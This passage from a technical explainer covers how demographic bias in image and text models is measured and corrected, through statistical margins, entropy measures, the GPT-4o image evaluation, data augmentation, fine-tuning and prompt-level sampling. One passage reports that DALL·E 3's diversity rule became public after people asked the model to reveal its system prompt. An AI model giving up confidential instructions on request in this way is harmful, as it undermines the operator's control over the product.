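Chance alone moves the measured share from one batch to the next. For *n* independent outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

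$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

It is widest when the true share is 50%, which is where a developer aiming for equal shares hopes to end up.

| Outputs per prompt | Margin at a true share of 50% | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±35 points | Luo and colleagues |
| 20 | ±22 points | Lyu and colleagues |
| 50 | ±14 points | the 2023 audit with crowd workers |
| 400 | ±5 points | Teo and colleagues, for each batch |

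If a corrected model draws 12 men and 8 women, the result is compatible with equal shares, with the workforce's 70% men, and with a small overshoot. Even fifty pictures are too few for a strict test, because a model whose true share is exactly 50% would miss that figure by more than five points about 48% of the time.

Averages over many prompts are much steadier than scores for single prompts. Luo and colleagues report that their overall scores differed by only 0.97% when they used one picture per prompt instead of eight. Such averages are good enough for ranking models, but they don't show whether the pictures of nurses match the target.

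Small samples cause a further problem when researchers select the prompts with the worst results, because some of those results are due to chance. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 scenes for their benchmark. They kept a scene if at least one of two AI raters judged that it leaned toward a stereotype in three pictures from Qwen-Image, an open model. When they drew three new pictures for each of 300 kept scenes, 61.2% leaned toward the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected scenes. The selection had therefore found a real difference, but the kept scenes would have appeared to improve on a second test even if a developer had changed nothing.

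Smith and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have achieved fairness should set an acceptable range in advance and allow for sampling and labelling errors. Suppose the range is 45% to 55% men. With 1,600 outputs, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so a measured 52% would pass because the interval from 49.5% to 54.5% is within the range. With 20 outputs, even a measured 50% would fail because the interval would be wider than the range.

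### Four measures

The *group share* is the fraction of outputs for one prompt that show group *g*:

$$\hat{p}_g = \frac{n_g}{n}$$

*Signed deviation* is that share minus the target share $t_g$:

$$d_g = \hat{p}_g - t_g$$

For men in the invented occupation, a positive value means too many men and a negative value too few.

*Normalised Shannon entropy* measures how evenly the outputs spread over *K* groups:

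$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\hat{p}_g\log\hat{p}_g$$

The measure is 0 when every output shows the same group and 1 when all groups have equal shares. A group with no outputs adds nothing to the sum. Some papers, such as *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), subtract this value from one, so higher scores mean less variety.

The *frequency of heterogeneous outputs* is the fraction of prompts in the set *P* whose outputs include at least two groups:

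$$F = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\mathbf{1}[\text{the outputs for prompt } j \text{ show at least two groups}]$$

The table applies these measures to the invented occupation. Because *F* needs many prompts, the last column instead gives the chance that a single prompt counts as heterogeneous when the developer generates 20 pictures.

| Share of men | Deviation from 50% | Deviation from 70% | Entropy | Chance of both genders in 20 pictures |
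|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +40 | +20 | 0.47 | 88% |
| 80% | +30 | +10 | 0.72 | 99% |
| 70% | +20 | 0 | 0.88 | over 99% |
| 50% | 0 | −20 | 1.00 | over 99% |
| 20% | −30 | −50 | 0.72 | 99% |

Entropy is 0.72 whether the share of men is 80% or 20%, because swapping the two groups' shares doesn't change the result. A correction that moved the share from 80% to 20% would leave entropy unchanged, while the signed deviation from equal shares would go from +30 to −30 percentage points. Esposito and colleagues' overshoot was similar. The share of dark-skinned people rose from 18% to 81%, but the entropy of the split between dark and other skin tones would have risen only from 0.68 to 0.70.

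Entropy is also highest when groups have equal shares. If a developer wanted outputs to match a workforce that is 70% men, the score would keep rising as the share of men fell below 70% toward 50%.

The frequency of heterogeneous outputs is an even weaker test, because a set of 20 pictures counts as heterogeneous even if only one shows a woman. The result also depends on how many pictures the developer generates. With four pictures per prompt instead of 20, the uncorrected model's chance of showing both genders falls from 88% to 34%. The measure is useful for finding prompts that almost always produce the same kind of person.

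Averaging signed deviation over prompts can hide bias, because deviations in opposite directions cancel. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) describes a model that draws every nurse and dancer as a woman and every doctor and engineer as a man, which gives an average deviation of zero.

Lyu and colleagues avoid the cancellation by using the signed score for single prompts and averaging absolute values for the whole model:

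$$\text{model bias} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\frac{|n_{m,j}-n_{f,j}|}{n_{m,j}+n_{f,j}}$$

Here $n_{m,j}$ and $n_{f,j}$ are the numbers of men and women drawn for prompt *j*. This average doesn't show the direction of the skew, so it can't replace the signed scores. It also gives a perfectly balanced model a score above 0, because chance imbalances no longer cancel. With 20 pictures per prompt, that score would be about 0.18.

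Some composite scores make large gaps look small. Luo and colleagues compare the output and target distributions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and rescale the result. A model that drew only men would score about 85 out of 100 against a target of equal shares of men and women. The three corrections they tested raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 86.64 to between 89.18 and 93.44, which is easy to misread as a small gain on an already good result.

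### OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o image generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) contains one of the more detailed demographic evaluations of a commercial image generator. OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor, DALL·E 3, on open prompts for individuals ("a doctor") and groups ("three construction workers"). It used 20 samples per prompt to calculate how often outputs were heterogeneous.

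| | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, GPT-4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
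| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |

Every summary measure improved. Among individuals, the share with light skin fell from 90% to 59% and the share with dark skin rose from 0% to 12%, but the share with "very dark" skin stayed at 0%.

The gender figures for individuals look odd at first. If 79% of the people are men and 21% women, the entropy of the whole pool is about 0.74, far above the reported 0.27. The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged. If all prompts carry equal weight, the pooled entropy has two parts:

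$$\text{pooled entropy} = \text{average entropy within prompts} + \text{variety between prompts}$$

Subtracting 0.27 from 0.74 leaves 0.47, so nearly two-thirds of the variety would come from differences between prompts. Some prompts would then produce almost all men and others mostly women. This is an inference, since OpenAI didn't publish shares for each prompt or explain how it combined them.

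The other gender measure supports the same conclusion. If every prompt had produced 79% men, about 99% of prompts would have shown both genders in 20 samples. The reported figure is 46%, so more than half the prompts gave 20 people of the same gender. Researchers can't tell from these totals whether the all-female prompts were the stereotypically female ones, but they can test this with the rank correlation between occupations.

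By contrast, every group prompt produced both genders, and entropy reached 0.95. GPT-4o evidently mixed men and women readily when asked for several people at once, but the genders were much less balanced across separate requests for one person.

Entropy also doesn't show how each group's share changed. For race, it nearly tripled for individuals, yet the share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. If the target were equal shares for all seven categories, or about 14% each, East Asian people would have gone from 7 points under the target to 12 points under, and Black people from 14 points under to 5 points over.

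OpenAI didn't adopt that target or any other. It wrote that its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance" of characteristics. The evaluation therefore measures bias, not fairness, in Smith and colleagues' terms. But OpenAI also planned to focus on increasing entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs. Entropy is highest at equal shares, so increasing it moves outputs toward equal shares.

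OpenAI also tested for the opposite failure, variety where there should be none. It used prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expected uniform results, and counted how often the people had the expected attributes. The score rose from 92% for DALL·E 3 to 97% for GPT-4o, so the added variety on open prompts did not lead to more ahistorical pictures, at least on OpenAI's own prompts. OpenAI considered this test saturated.

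The precision of these results is hard to judge because OpenAI did not report the number of prompts or the error rate of its automated labels.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI's more recent image system cards contain no demographic evaluation. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, covers prohibited content, biological risks and the marking of generated images. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, divides unsafe outputs into categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. Neither reports group shares, entropy or a new score for ahistorical pictures. OpenAI may still measure these internally, but outsiders can't tell from the cards whether the 2025 improvement lasted.

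Google DeepMind publishes no figures of this kind in its cards for two recent image models, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). Both cards contain long tables of human preference scores for picture quality and editing. The product page for the first model, also known as Nano Banana 2, mentions evaluations of "representation" but gives no results.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reports in its service card *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) that the model drew 52% women and 48% men for prompts about retail products that needed a face but didn't mention gender. AWS also tested 14 occupations, including CEO, judge and social worker, and found a gender disparity below 5% in every one. The occupation result is more informative because a pooled 52/48 split could hide opposite skews.

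AWS says it designed the model to return diverse results "without specifying a desired distribution", but these results are close to equal shares. AWS doesn't define "disparity" or give the number of pictures. If "disparity" means the gap between the shares of men and women, confirming a gap below five points for a single balanced occupation would take more than 1,500 pictures. The figures are now mostly of historical interest, since AWS's *Nova Canvas* documentation lists September 30, 2026 as the model's end-of-life date.

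Outside researchers provide some of the missing data. Dai and colleagues had an AI model rate pictures from open prompts on a scale from 0 to 5, where higher means more stereotypical. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, close to the older Stable Diffusion 3 at 3.22. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the prompts, so its average covers only the rest. The scenes also came from a set that Dai and colleagues had selected because Qwen-Image leaned toward a stereotype, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. The ratings can't be converted into a share of men or women either, so they don't measure how far outputs are from a demographic target.

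## Balancing training data and fine-tuning toward a neutral distribution

If 90% of the people a model draws in an occupation are men, a developer can try to correct this by changing the model itself. The developer can balance the data before training or fine-tune the trained model on a balanced set of new pictures. The model can also be trained without a balanced set, by directly reducing the gap between its outputs and the target distribution. Prompt-based correction, by contrast, doesn't change the model, and training only on counter-stereotypical examples omits the majority group from the data.

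### Reweighting data and swapping words

The simplest correction changes how much each training item counts. If a group has share $s_g$ in the data and share $t_g$ in the target, each of its items gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{t_g}{s_g}$$

With 900 pictures of men and 100 of women in the invented occupation, a target of equal shares gives each picture of a man a weight of 0.56 and each picture of a woman a weight of 5. The workforce target of 70% men gives weights of 0.78 and 3. Developers can get a similar effect by repeating items about the smaller group or dropping items about the larger one. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes both options. But repeating the 100 pictures of women nine times adds no new women, and dropping 800 pictures of men throws away most of the data.

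With text, software can create the missing items. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds a copy of each text with the gendered words swapped. For a dataset *D* and a swapping rule *c*, the new dataset is

$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x,y) \in D\}$$

where *x* is a text and *y* is the correct answer attached to it, if there is one. The answer stays the same in the copy.

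Take the sentence "The engineer finished her report, and the manager thanked her."

1. The software looks for words on a list of gendered pairs and finds "her" twice.
2. It looks up the partner of "her" and finds two candidates, "his" and "him".
3. It checks the grammar. The first "her" is possessive and becomes "his", while the second is an object and becomes "him".
4. It adds "The engineer finished his report, and the manager thanked him" to the data and keeps the original.

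Without the third step, the copy could read "The engineer finished him report".

This method adds a gender-swapped copy of every text, so it always produces equal shares of men and women. A corpus with 900 male engineers and 100 female ones ends up with 1,000 of each. *It's All in the Name* (2019) proposed replacing texts with their swapped versions instead of adding copies, and a developer could use that to reach other targets. For example, swapping a random quarter of the texts would lower the share of men from 90% to 70%.

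Swapping gendered words can also make true sentences false. It would turn Queen Elizabeth into a king, so Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a proper name. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set built from swapped texts, treats a swap as invalid if it changes the gender of a historical person. Errors also occur in sentences without names, as when "She gave birth in March" becomes "He gave birth in March". *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that a manual check of 500 swapped sentences found 22 (4.4%) incorrect. Most of these had mismatched pronouns, such as a sentence about the baseball player Onelki Garcia that continued "as she only allowed 1 hit".

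Skipping sentences with names avoids such errors but leaves those sentences as skewed as before. Hiding the names during training doesn't solve the problem either. Real texts contain names, and *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that the gender correlations then persist. *It's All in the Name* therefore swaps names too, using pairs matched by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender.

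Swapping gendered words is harder still in languages with grammatical gender, because other words in the sentence have to change along with the noun. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoided this by swapping gender in the English sentences and machine-translating the results. Any bias in the translation system can then re-enter the data.

In an early study, Lu and colleagues tested a system that works out which words in a text refer to the same person. Augmenting its training data reduced its occupational gender bias by 66%, and its accuracy score rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4. That system doesn't generate text, and results for models that do are weaker. Görge and colleagues removed stereotypes from a text dataset and balanced its representation of groups, using gender, religion and age as test cases. They then fine-tuned language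 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on it. The data became less biased, but the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks.

They also warn that fine-tuning on any text can change a model's benchmark scores. A fair test therefore compares the new model with both the original model and one fine-tuned on the uncorrected version of the same text.

### Fine-tuning on synthetic pictures

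A photograph has no pronoun to swap, so Esposito and colleagues generated a balanced set of pictures instead. Their 2023 experiment is now history, since it used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its successor SDXL, but it shows clearly how the method works:

1. The team wrote prompts from a template with slots for camera shot, age, ethnicity, gender, profession, clothing and location. The slots included 57 ethnicities and 170 professions.
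2. A language model, GPT-3.5, made the prompts more descriptive.
3. SDXL drew about 89,000 pictures from them.
4. The team fine-tuned both image models on these pictures, once with gender and ethnicity words in the captions and once without.
5. They tested each model on 340 open prompts, with ten pictures per prompt.

| Share of women in the output | Before | Captions with gender and ethnicity | Captions without them |
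|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 31% | 47% | 61% |
| SDXL | 32% | 31% | 38% |

The team divided the share of women by the share of men and counted a result of at least 0.8 as fair. The overshoot to 61% women gives a ratio of 1.57, which passes, but dividing the share of men by the share of women gives 0.64, which would fail. A developer who wants a neutral distribution needs to apply the threshold to both ratios.

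SDXL hardly changed, and Esposito and colleagues left the reason for future research. The caption effect that Seshadri and colleagues found may be part of the reason, since training on captions that all name a gender would do little for prompts that don't name one. That explanation fits SDXL but not Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gained 16 points from such captions.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the gender and ethnicity words did not make its pictures worse. In comparisons with the original model, people preferred the new faces 64.1% of the time and found the new pictures more photorealistic 55.1% of the time. An automated score for how well pictures matched their prompts changed by only 0.003. Some of the gain in quality may come from the training pictures, which were generated by SDXL, a stronger model. A developer fine-tuning the best available model would have no stronger model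 to generate training pictures.

### Why balanced data can still give skewed outputs

Fine-tuning shifts a model away from what it already learned, so the result depends on the starting model. When Esposito and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 11,900 pictures of people with medium skin tones only, the share of generated people with medium skin rose from 2% to 32%, while 66% still had light skin. Even allowing for rough skin-tone labels, the output was very far from matching the training data.

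Group traits are also correlated with other features. Suppose a training set for the invented occupation has 500 men and 500 women, and 400 of the men but only 100 of the women wear suits. A model that matched this distribution exactly would draw 50% men for a prompt naming only the occupation, but 80% men if the user added "in a suit".

In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2026) measured this effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adding "wearing a scarf" to a prompt for an assistant raised their measure of gender imbalance from under 0.6 to over 0.9, where 0 is perfect balance. Adding "carrying a briefcase" reduced the imbalance for secretaries and other roles that the model usually drew as women. The colour of a hat also affected the imbalance.

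Gender associations are hard to separate from the rest of the picture. For the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", Li and colleagues removed the part of the word representations that pointed toward "woman". Removing it from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone barely changed the gender. Removing it from both "an assistant" and "a pink hat" gave male features in one version, but when the team included more of the words, the picture showed a hat and no person. They attribute the missing person to the link between "woman" and "human" in the model.

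A dataset could avoid the problem by balancing every combination of traits, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with each added trait. Even with only two options for clothing, Esposito and colleagues' template allows about 1.05 million combinations, roughly twelve times the number of pictures they made.

### Training on the distribution itself

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023), Shen, Du and colleagues fine-tuned a model without a balanced dataset. The model generated images during training, and a *distribution-matching loss* penalised it when the mix of people in them differed from the target.

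For gender, one training step works like this:

1. The model generates 24 pictures from the same prompt.
2. Software finds the largest face in each picture and estimates the probability that it shows a man or a woman.
3. The software draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution, such as 50% men and 50% women.
4. It assigns the labels to the pictures so that the faces need as little total change as possible.
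5. It averages over all possible draws, which gives each picture a most likely label and a confidence in that label.
6. Training pushes each face toward its label, but ignores pictures whose confidence is below 0.8.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge C]\; L_{\text{CE}}\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the software's estimate for picture *i*, $y_i$ its assigned label, $c_i$ the confidence and *C* the threshold. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label.

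Suppose the batch for the invented occupation has 22 men and 2 women, and the target is equal shares. The two women keep the label "woman", and the eight men whose faces the software rates closest to a woman's also get that label. The ten men rated furthest from a woman keep the label "man". The other four men could get either label, because a random draw of 24 labels often contains a few more or fewer than 12 women, so the loss ignores them. A different target changes only the draw in the third step.

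On its own, this loss could ruin the pictures, since the model might change anything that made the software classify the person as a woman. Shen and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the original model and generated each picture with both models from the same starting noise. A second loss penalises differences between the two pictures, as measured by CLIP and by DINO, an image model trained without captions. This penalty has a weight of 8 if the original picture already fits its label. If the person has to change, the weight falls to 1.6 for the background and 0.32 for the face. A third loss keeps the new faces similar to photographs of real faces.

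Adjusting the model requires tracing the loss back through about 20 denoising steps. In the exact calculation, the effects of these steps multiply and the numbers grow extremely large. In a test of this method, the loss did not fall at all over 1,000 rounds of training. Shen and colleagues used an approximation that treats the noisy picture at each step as fixed, which removes the multiplication.

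They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. The table gives the average gap between the shares of any two groups, where 0 means equal shares:

| Training target | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap between combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

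A gender gap of 0.67 means that the more common gender made up about 84% of the pictures for an average occupation, and a gap of 0.23 means about 62%. The team used 60 pictures per occupation to measure gender, so even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance.

The race result depends on coarse categories. Because the software had trouble telling some groups apart, Shen and colleagues combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one of four groups. The "equal" target therefore gives all three a combined 25%.

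The correction only partly carried over to prompts with other wording. On 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the race gap fell from 0.39 to 0.30. For the prompt "A beautiful painting of woman", the new model still drew women, and more of them were Asian, but it did not draw more Black or Indian women.

The average match between pictures and prompts stayed at 0.39 on CLIP's scale. But when the lead author compared pictures for 19 everyday prompts, the flaws noticed were an unnatural facial texture in one picture, noisier cartoons, and a less recognisable Snoop Dogg. This is one person's judgment of a small sample, and the original model sometimes produced unnatural pictures too.

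The drawbacks also depended on which part of the model the team trained. They recommend training the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. Training the network that removes the noise could damage skin texture. It also produced faces that the software labelled as one gender and people saw as the other, so the measured balance was partly wrong. The final scores come from separately trained software, which reduces this risk but doesn't replace checks by people.

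Forcing a balance can harm the images far more when the prompt has strong gender associations. In Li and colleagues' tests with added clothing and objects, FairQueue, which works through prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged, reduced the average gender imbalance from 0.69 to 0.04. But the prompt-following score fell from 0.63 to 0.45, and many of the people no longer looked like they belonged to the intended profession.

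### Neutral judgments for text models

A text model can represent men and women equally often and still judge them differently. Wei, Abdullah and Huang (2025) address this difference in judgment in *Mitigating Gender Bias via Fostering Exploratory Thinking in LLMs*, where "neutral" means equal treatment rather than equal representation.

The researchers had a language model write pairs of short, morally ambiguous stories that differed only in the main character's gender, and then judge each character. In one pair, a programmer with a deadline waits for a team lead who is always late. The model labeled the decision to wait immoral when the programmer was Alex, a man, and moral when the programmer was Ava, a woman. The researchers kept only the pairs with conflicting verdicts, showed the model both verdicts, and asked it for a balanced judgment of each story that covered what was good and bad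 about the decision.

The team used these balanced judgments as training data. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to write them, while in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), it learns to make the balanced judgment more likely than the original one. For comparison, the team also tried a form of counterfactual augmentation, in which each story appeared once with its own verdict and once with the verdict on the other gender.

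The table shows four of the results:

- **Conflicting verdicts** counts the pairs, out of 908 from a separate benchmark, in which the man and the woman got different verdicts.
- **Stereotype gap** is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit an occupational stereotype and sentences that contradict it, on a test of which person a pronoun refers to.
- **Pronoun accuracy** is the average over both kinds of sentence.
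- **General knowledge** is the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model and training | Conflicting verdicts | Stereotype gap | Pronoun accuracy | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 136 | 41.3 | 51.5 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 61 | 22.6 | 49.9 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 76 | 18.4 | 48.2 | 65.6 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 73 | 10.7 | 48.0 | 64.9 |
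| Mistral 7B, original | 80 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 71 | 8.0 | 45.4 | 56.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0 | 3.0 | 31.2 | 51.2 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 77 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 53.6 |

Fine-tuning on neutral judgments gave the best compromise. It more than halved Llama's conflicting verdicts while lowering its general knowledge score by 0.6 points. In 73.4% of the conflicts that disappeared, the model gave both characters a clear verdict of "moral" or "immoral", so it had not simply become vague.

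The smallest stereotype gaps partly reflect worse performance. After counterfactual augmentation, Mistral's gap fell from 20.5 to 4.6, but its average accuracy also fell from 42.2 to 26.0. Much of the gap closed because the model got worse at sentences that fit the stereotype, and it got worse at the others too. The version of Mistral with no conflicting verdicts has the same weakness and lost 7.6 points of general knowledge. Its lack of conflicts does not by itself show less bias, since a model that gave every story the same verdict would also have none.

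Effects on truthfulness were mixed. On a test of common misconceptions with eight possible answers, fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 53.3 to 57.0 and lowered Mistral's from 51.4 to 48.2. DPO alone raised Mistral's score to 62.5 but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 6.8 points.

### Effects on untreated traits

Training against one bias can make others worse, which researchers call *bias spillover*. Two studies of gender training seem to disagree about it.

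Wei and colleagues also tested Llama on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. Fine-tuning on their gender stories seems to have reduced other biases rather than worsened them. Accuracy rose in all nine categories, including race, religion and disability, and the average went from 76.1% to 84.9%.

But BBQ has two kinds of questions. Some give enough information to answer. Others are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. One example mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three language models with DPO on BBQ's gender questions and scored the two kinds separately. Accuracy rose for every trait when they combined the questions, much as in Wei and colleagues' results. For physical appearance, the combined figure hid a loss:

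| Change in accuracy on physical appearance | All questions | Enough information | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 points | +25.1 | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 points | +20.3 | −14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 points | +8.8 | −2.4 |

Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability. The models apparently became more likely to pick a person when the question was about someone's appearance, which helps when the text supports an answer and hurts when it doesn't. A rise in combined accuracy, like the one Wei and colleagues report, therefore doesn't rule out spillover. These figures don't show whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes, because accuracy treats both wrong answers alike.

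Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, tested more models and methods, though none of the methods balanced the training data. In 160 experiments on ten language models, they changed the models' internal signals, weights or prompts to reduce one bias at a time. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments, and the score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on other biases. This score combines stereotyping with the ability to recognise a sensible continuation of a text, so some of the decline is lost coherence rather than added bias.

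The evidence for image models is weaker. When Shen and colleagues trained on race alone, the gender gap rose from 0.67 to 0.74, but results varied so much between occupations that the rise could be chance. When they trained on gender and race together, the average share of people classed as old fell from 20.2% to 14.7%, again with large differences between occupations. One possible reason is that image models tend to draw women younger than men, so adding women would lower the average age.

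Shen and colleagues corrected this by adding age to the target, at 75% young and 25% old. They applied these proportions within each gender and race, because the model could otherwise match the overall share while drawing young white women and old Black men. The share of old people then averaged 24.8%, and the gender and race gaps stayed as small as before.

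## Changing prompts and sampling when the model is used

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, and a new target means more training. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose which group to show each time a prompt arrives. In the simplest version, software draws a group at random from the target distribution and adds it to the prompt. With a target of equal shares, about half of the open prompts for the invented occupation get the word "woman" and the rest get "man". The model's bias toward men no longer matters, as long as the model follows the added word and changes nothing else.

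### OpenAI's changes to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* dates OpenAI's change to DALL·E 2 to July 18, 2022. OpenAI made the change "at the system level" after early users flagged biased pictures. It was meant to make the pictures generated from open prompts better reflect the world's population. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't say whether the software added words to the prompt or did something else.

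OpenAI was more open about DALL·E 3 in 2023. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI responded by changing how ChatGPT passes requests to the image model:

1. The user asks ChatGPT for a picture.
2. ChatGPT follows its system prompt and writes a more detailed description.
3. If the request leaves people's traits open, ChatGPT fills in specific ones.
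4. DALL·E 3 draws the picture from the rewritten description.

The system card doesn't include the diversity instruction. The Decoder's *Nach diesen Regeln generiert OpenAIs DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT eure KI-Bilder* quotes a rule that begins "Diversify depictions of ALL images with people to include DESCENT and GENDER". The text came from asking the model for its instructions, which is unreliable. But The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that different accounts got the same text, so the model is less likely to have invented it.

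OpenAI scored how well several setups rewrote prompts in the way it wanted. The scores mean something only in comparison with each other:

| System prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| After tuning | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Tuning the system prompt raised the score by only 3.2 points, while a second rewrite would have added another 11 to 13. OpenAI still launched with the setup that scored 64.0, because a second rewrite would have made the product slower and more complex.

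The pictures may not have changed much either. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals still showed men 86% of the time and White people 90% of the time. OpenAI says DALL·E 3 ran "via a tool call", which implies that a chat model passed on the prompts. If the diversity instruction was still in place, it had little effect on pictures of one person.

The 2023 card acknowledges side effects. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park also changed the blurred background behind him. In a picture of two musicians, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, while describing him as African had no such effect. In a scene about tiny potato kings, the rewritten prompt put a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled white woman among the potato citizens. Google's Gemini later had a broadly similar failure that was much more public.

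### Drawing the group from an explicit target

An instruction to "diversify" leaves the actual shares to the language model. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, make them explicit. They start by writing the output of an image model as a mixture:

$$p(x \mid y) = \sum_{z} p(x \mid z, y)\,p(z \mid y)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* the prompt and *z* a trait such as gender. The last factor is the share of each group, which normally comes from the model's training. FairT2I replaces this share with a distribution that the developer chooses. A language model lists the traits that the prompt leaves open, and software draws one value for each and adds the values to the end of the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".

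The draw follows a Boltzmann distribution, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities:

$$p(z \mid y) = \frac{\exp\big(s(y,z)/T\big)}{\sum_{z'}\exp\big(s(y,z')/T\big)}$$

The score $s(y,z)$ says how strongly group *z* goes with the prompt, and the temperature *T* flattens the differences between scores. Sakurai and Sato suggest using the logarithm of each group's share of the workforce as its score. For the invented occupation, with 70% men and 30% women, the odds of drawing a man are then

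$$\frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/T}$$

| Temperature | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 54% | 46% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% |
| Approaching infinity | 50% | 50% |

A temperature of 1 reproduces the workforce's gender shares, and higher temperatures approach equal shares, so adjusting temperature covers both neutral targets and everything between them. No positive temperature gives women a majority, because the odds of generating a man start above 1, and a number above 1 stays above 1 when raised to any positive power. A developer who wants the counter-stereotypical 30% men has to change the scores, for instance by using log 0.3 for men and log 0.7 for women.

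Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the workforce skew, by the same arithmetic as a guidance scale above 1. If the list has three genders, each one's share approaches a third, rather than half, as the temperature rises. But a group whose recorded share is zero stays at zero at any finite temperature, because its score is minus infinity.

Sakurai and Sato tested only the equal-shares version, so the temperatures in the table are arithmetic rather than measured results. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two different language models making the lists, and 20 people rated grids of nine pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. For occupations, the results were:

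| Who lists the open traits | Diversity | Match with prompt | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original prompt) | 2.79 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.79 | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.75 | 3.93 | 4.04 |

The gain in diversity is large, and the cost is a slightly worse match with the prompt.

The method failed for nurses when DeepSeek made the lists. The five most common categories were all women and covered about 94% of the pictures. This looks more like a lack of correction than the overcorrection Sakurai and Sato call it, because the uncorrected model's top five were also all women and covered about 95%. DeepSeek listed only one gender for 35 of the 131 occupations, and a random draw can't balance gender when the list has only one. With GPT-4o, which usually listed three genders, three of the five most common categories for nurses were men.

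### When the model doesn't follow the added word

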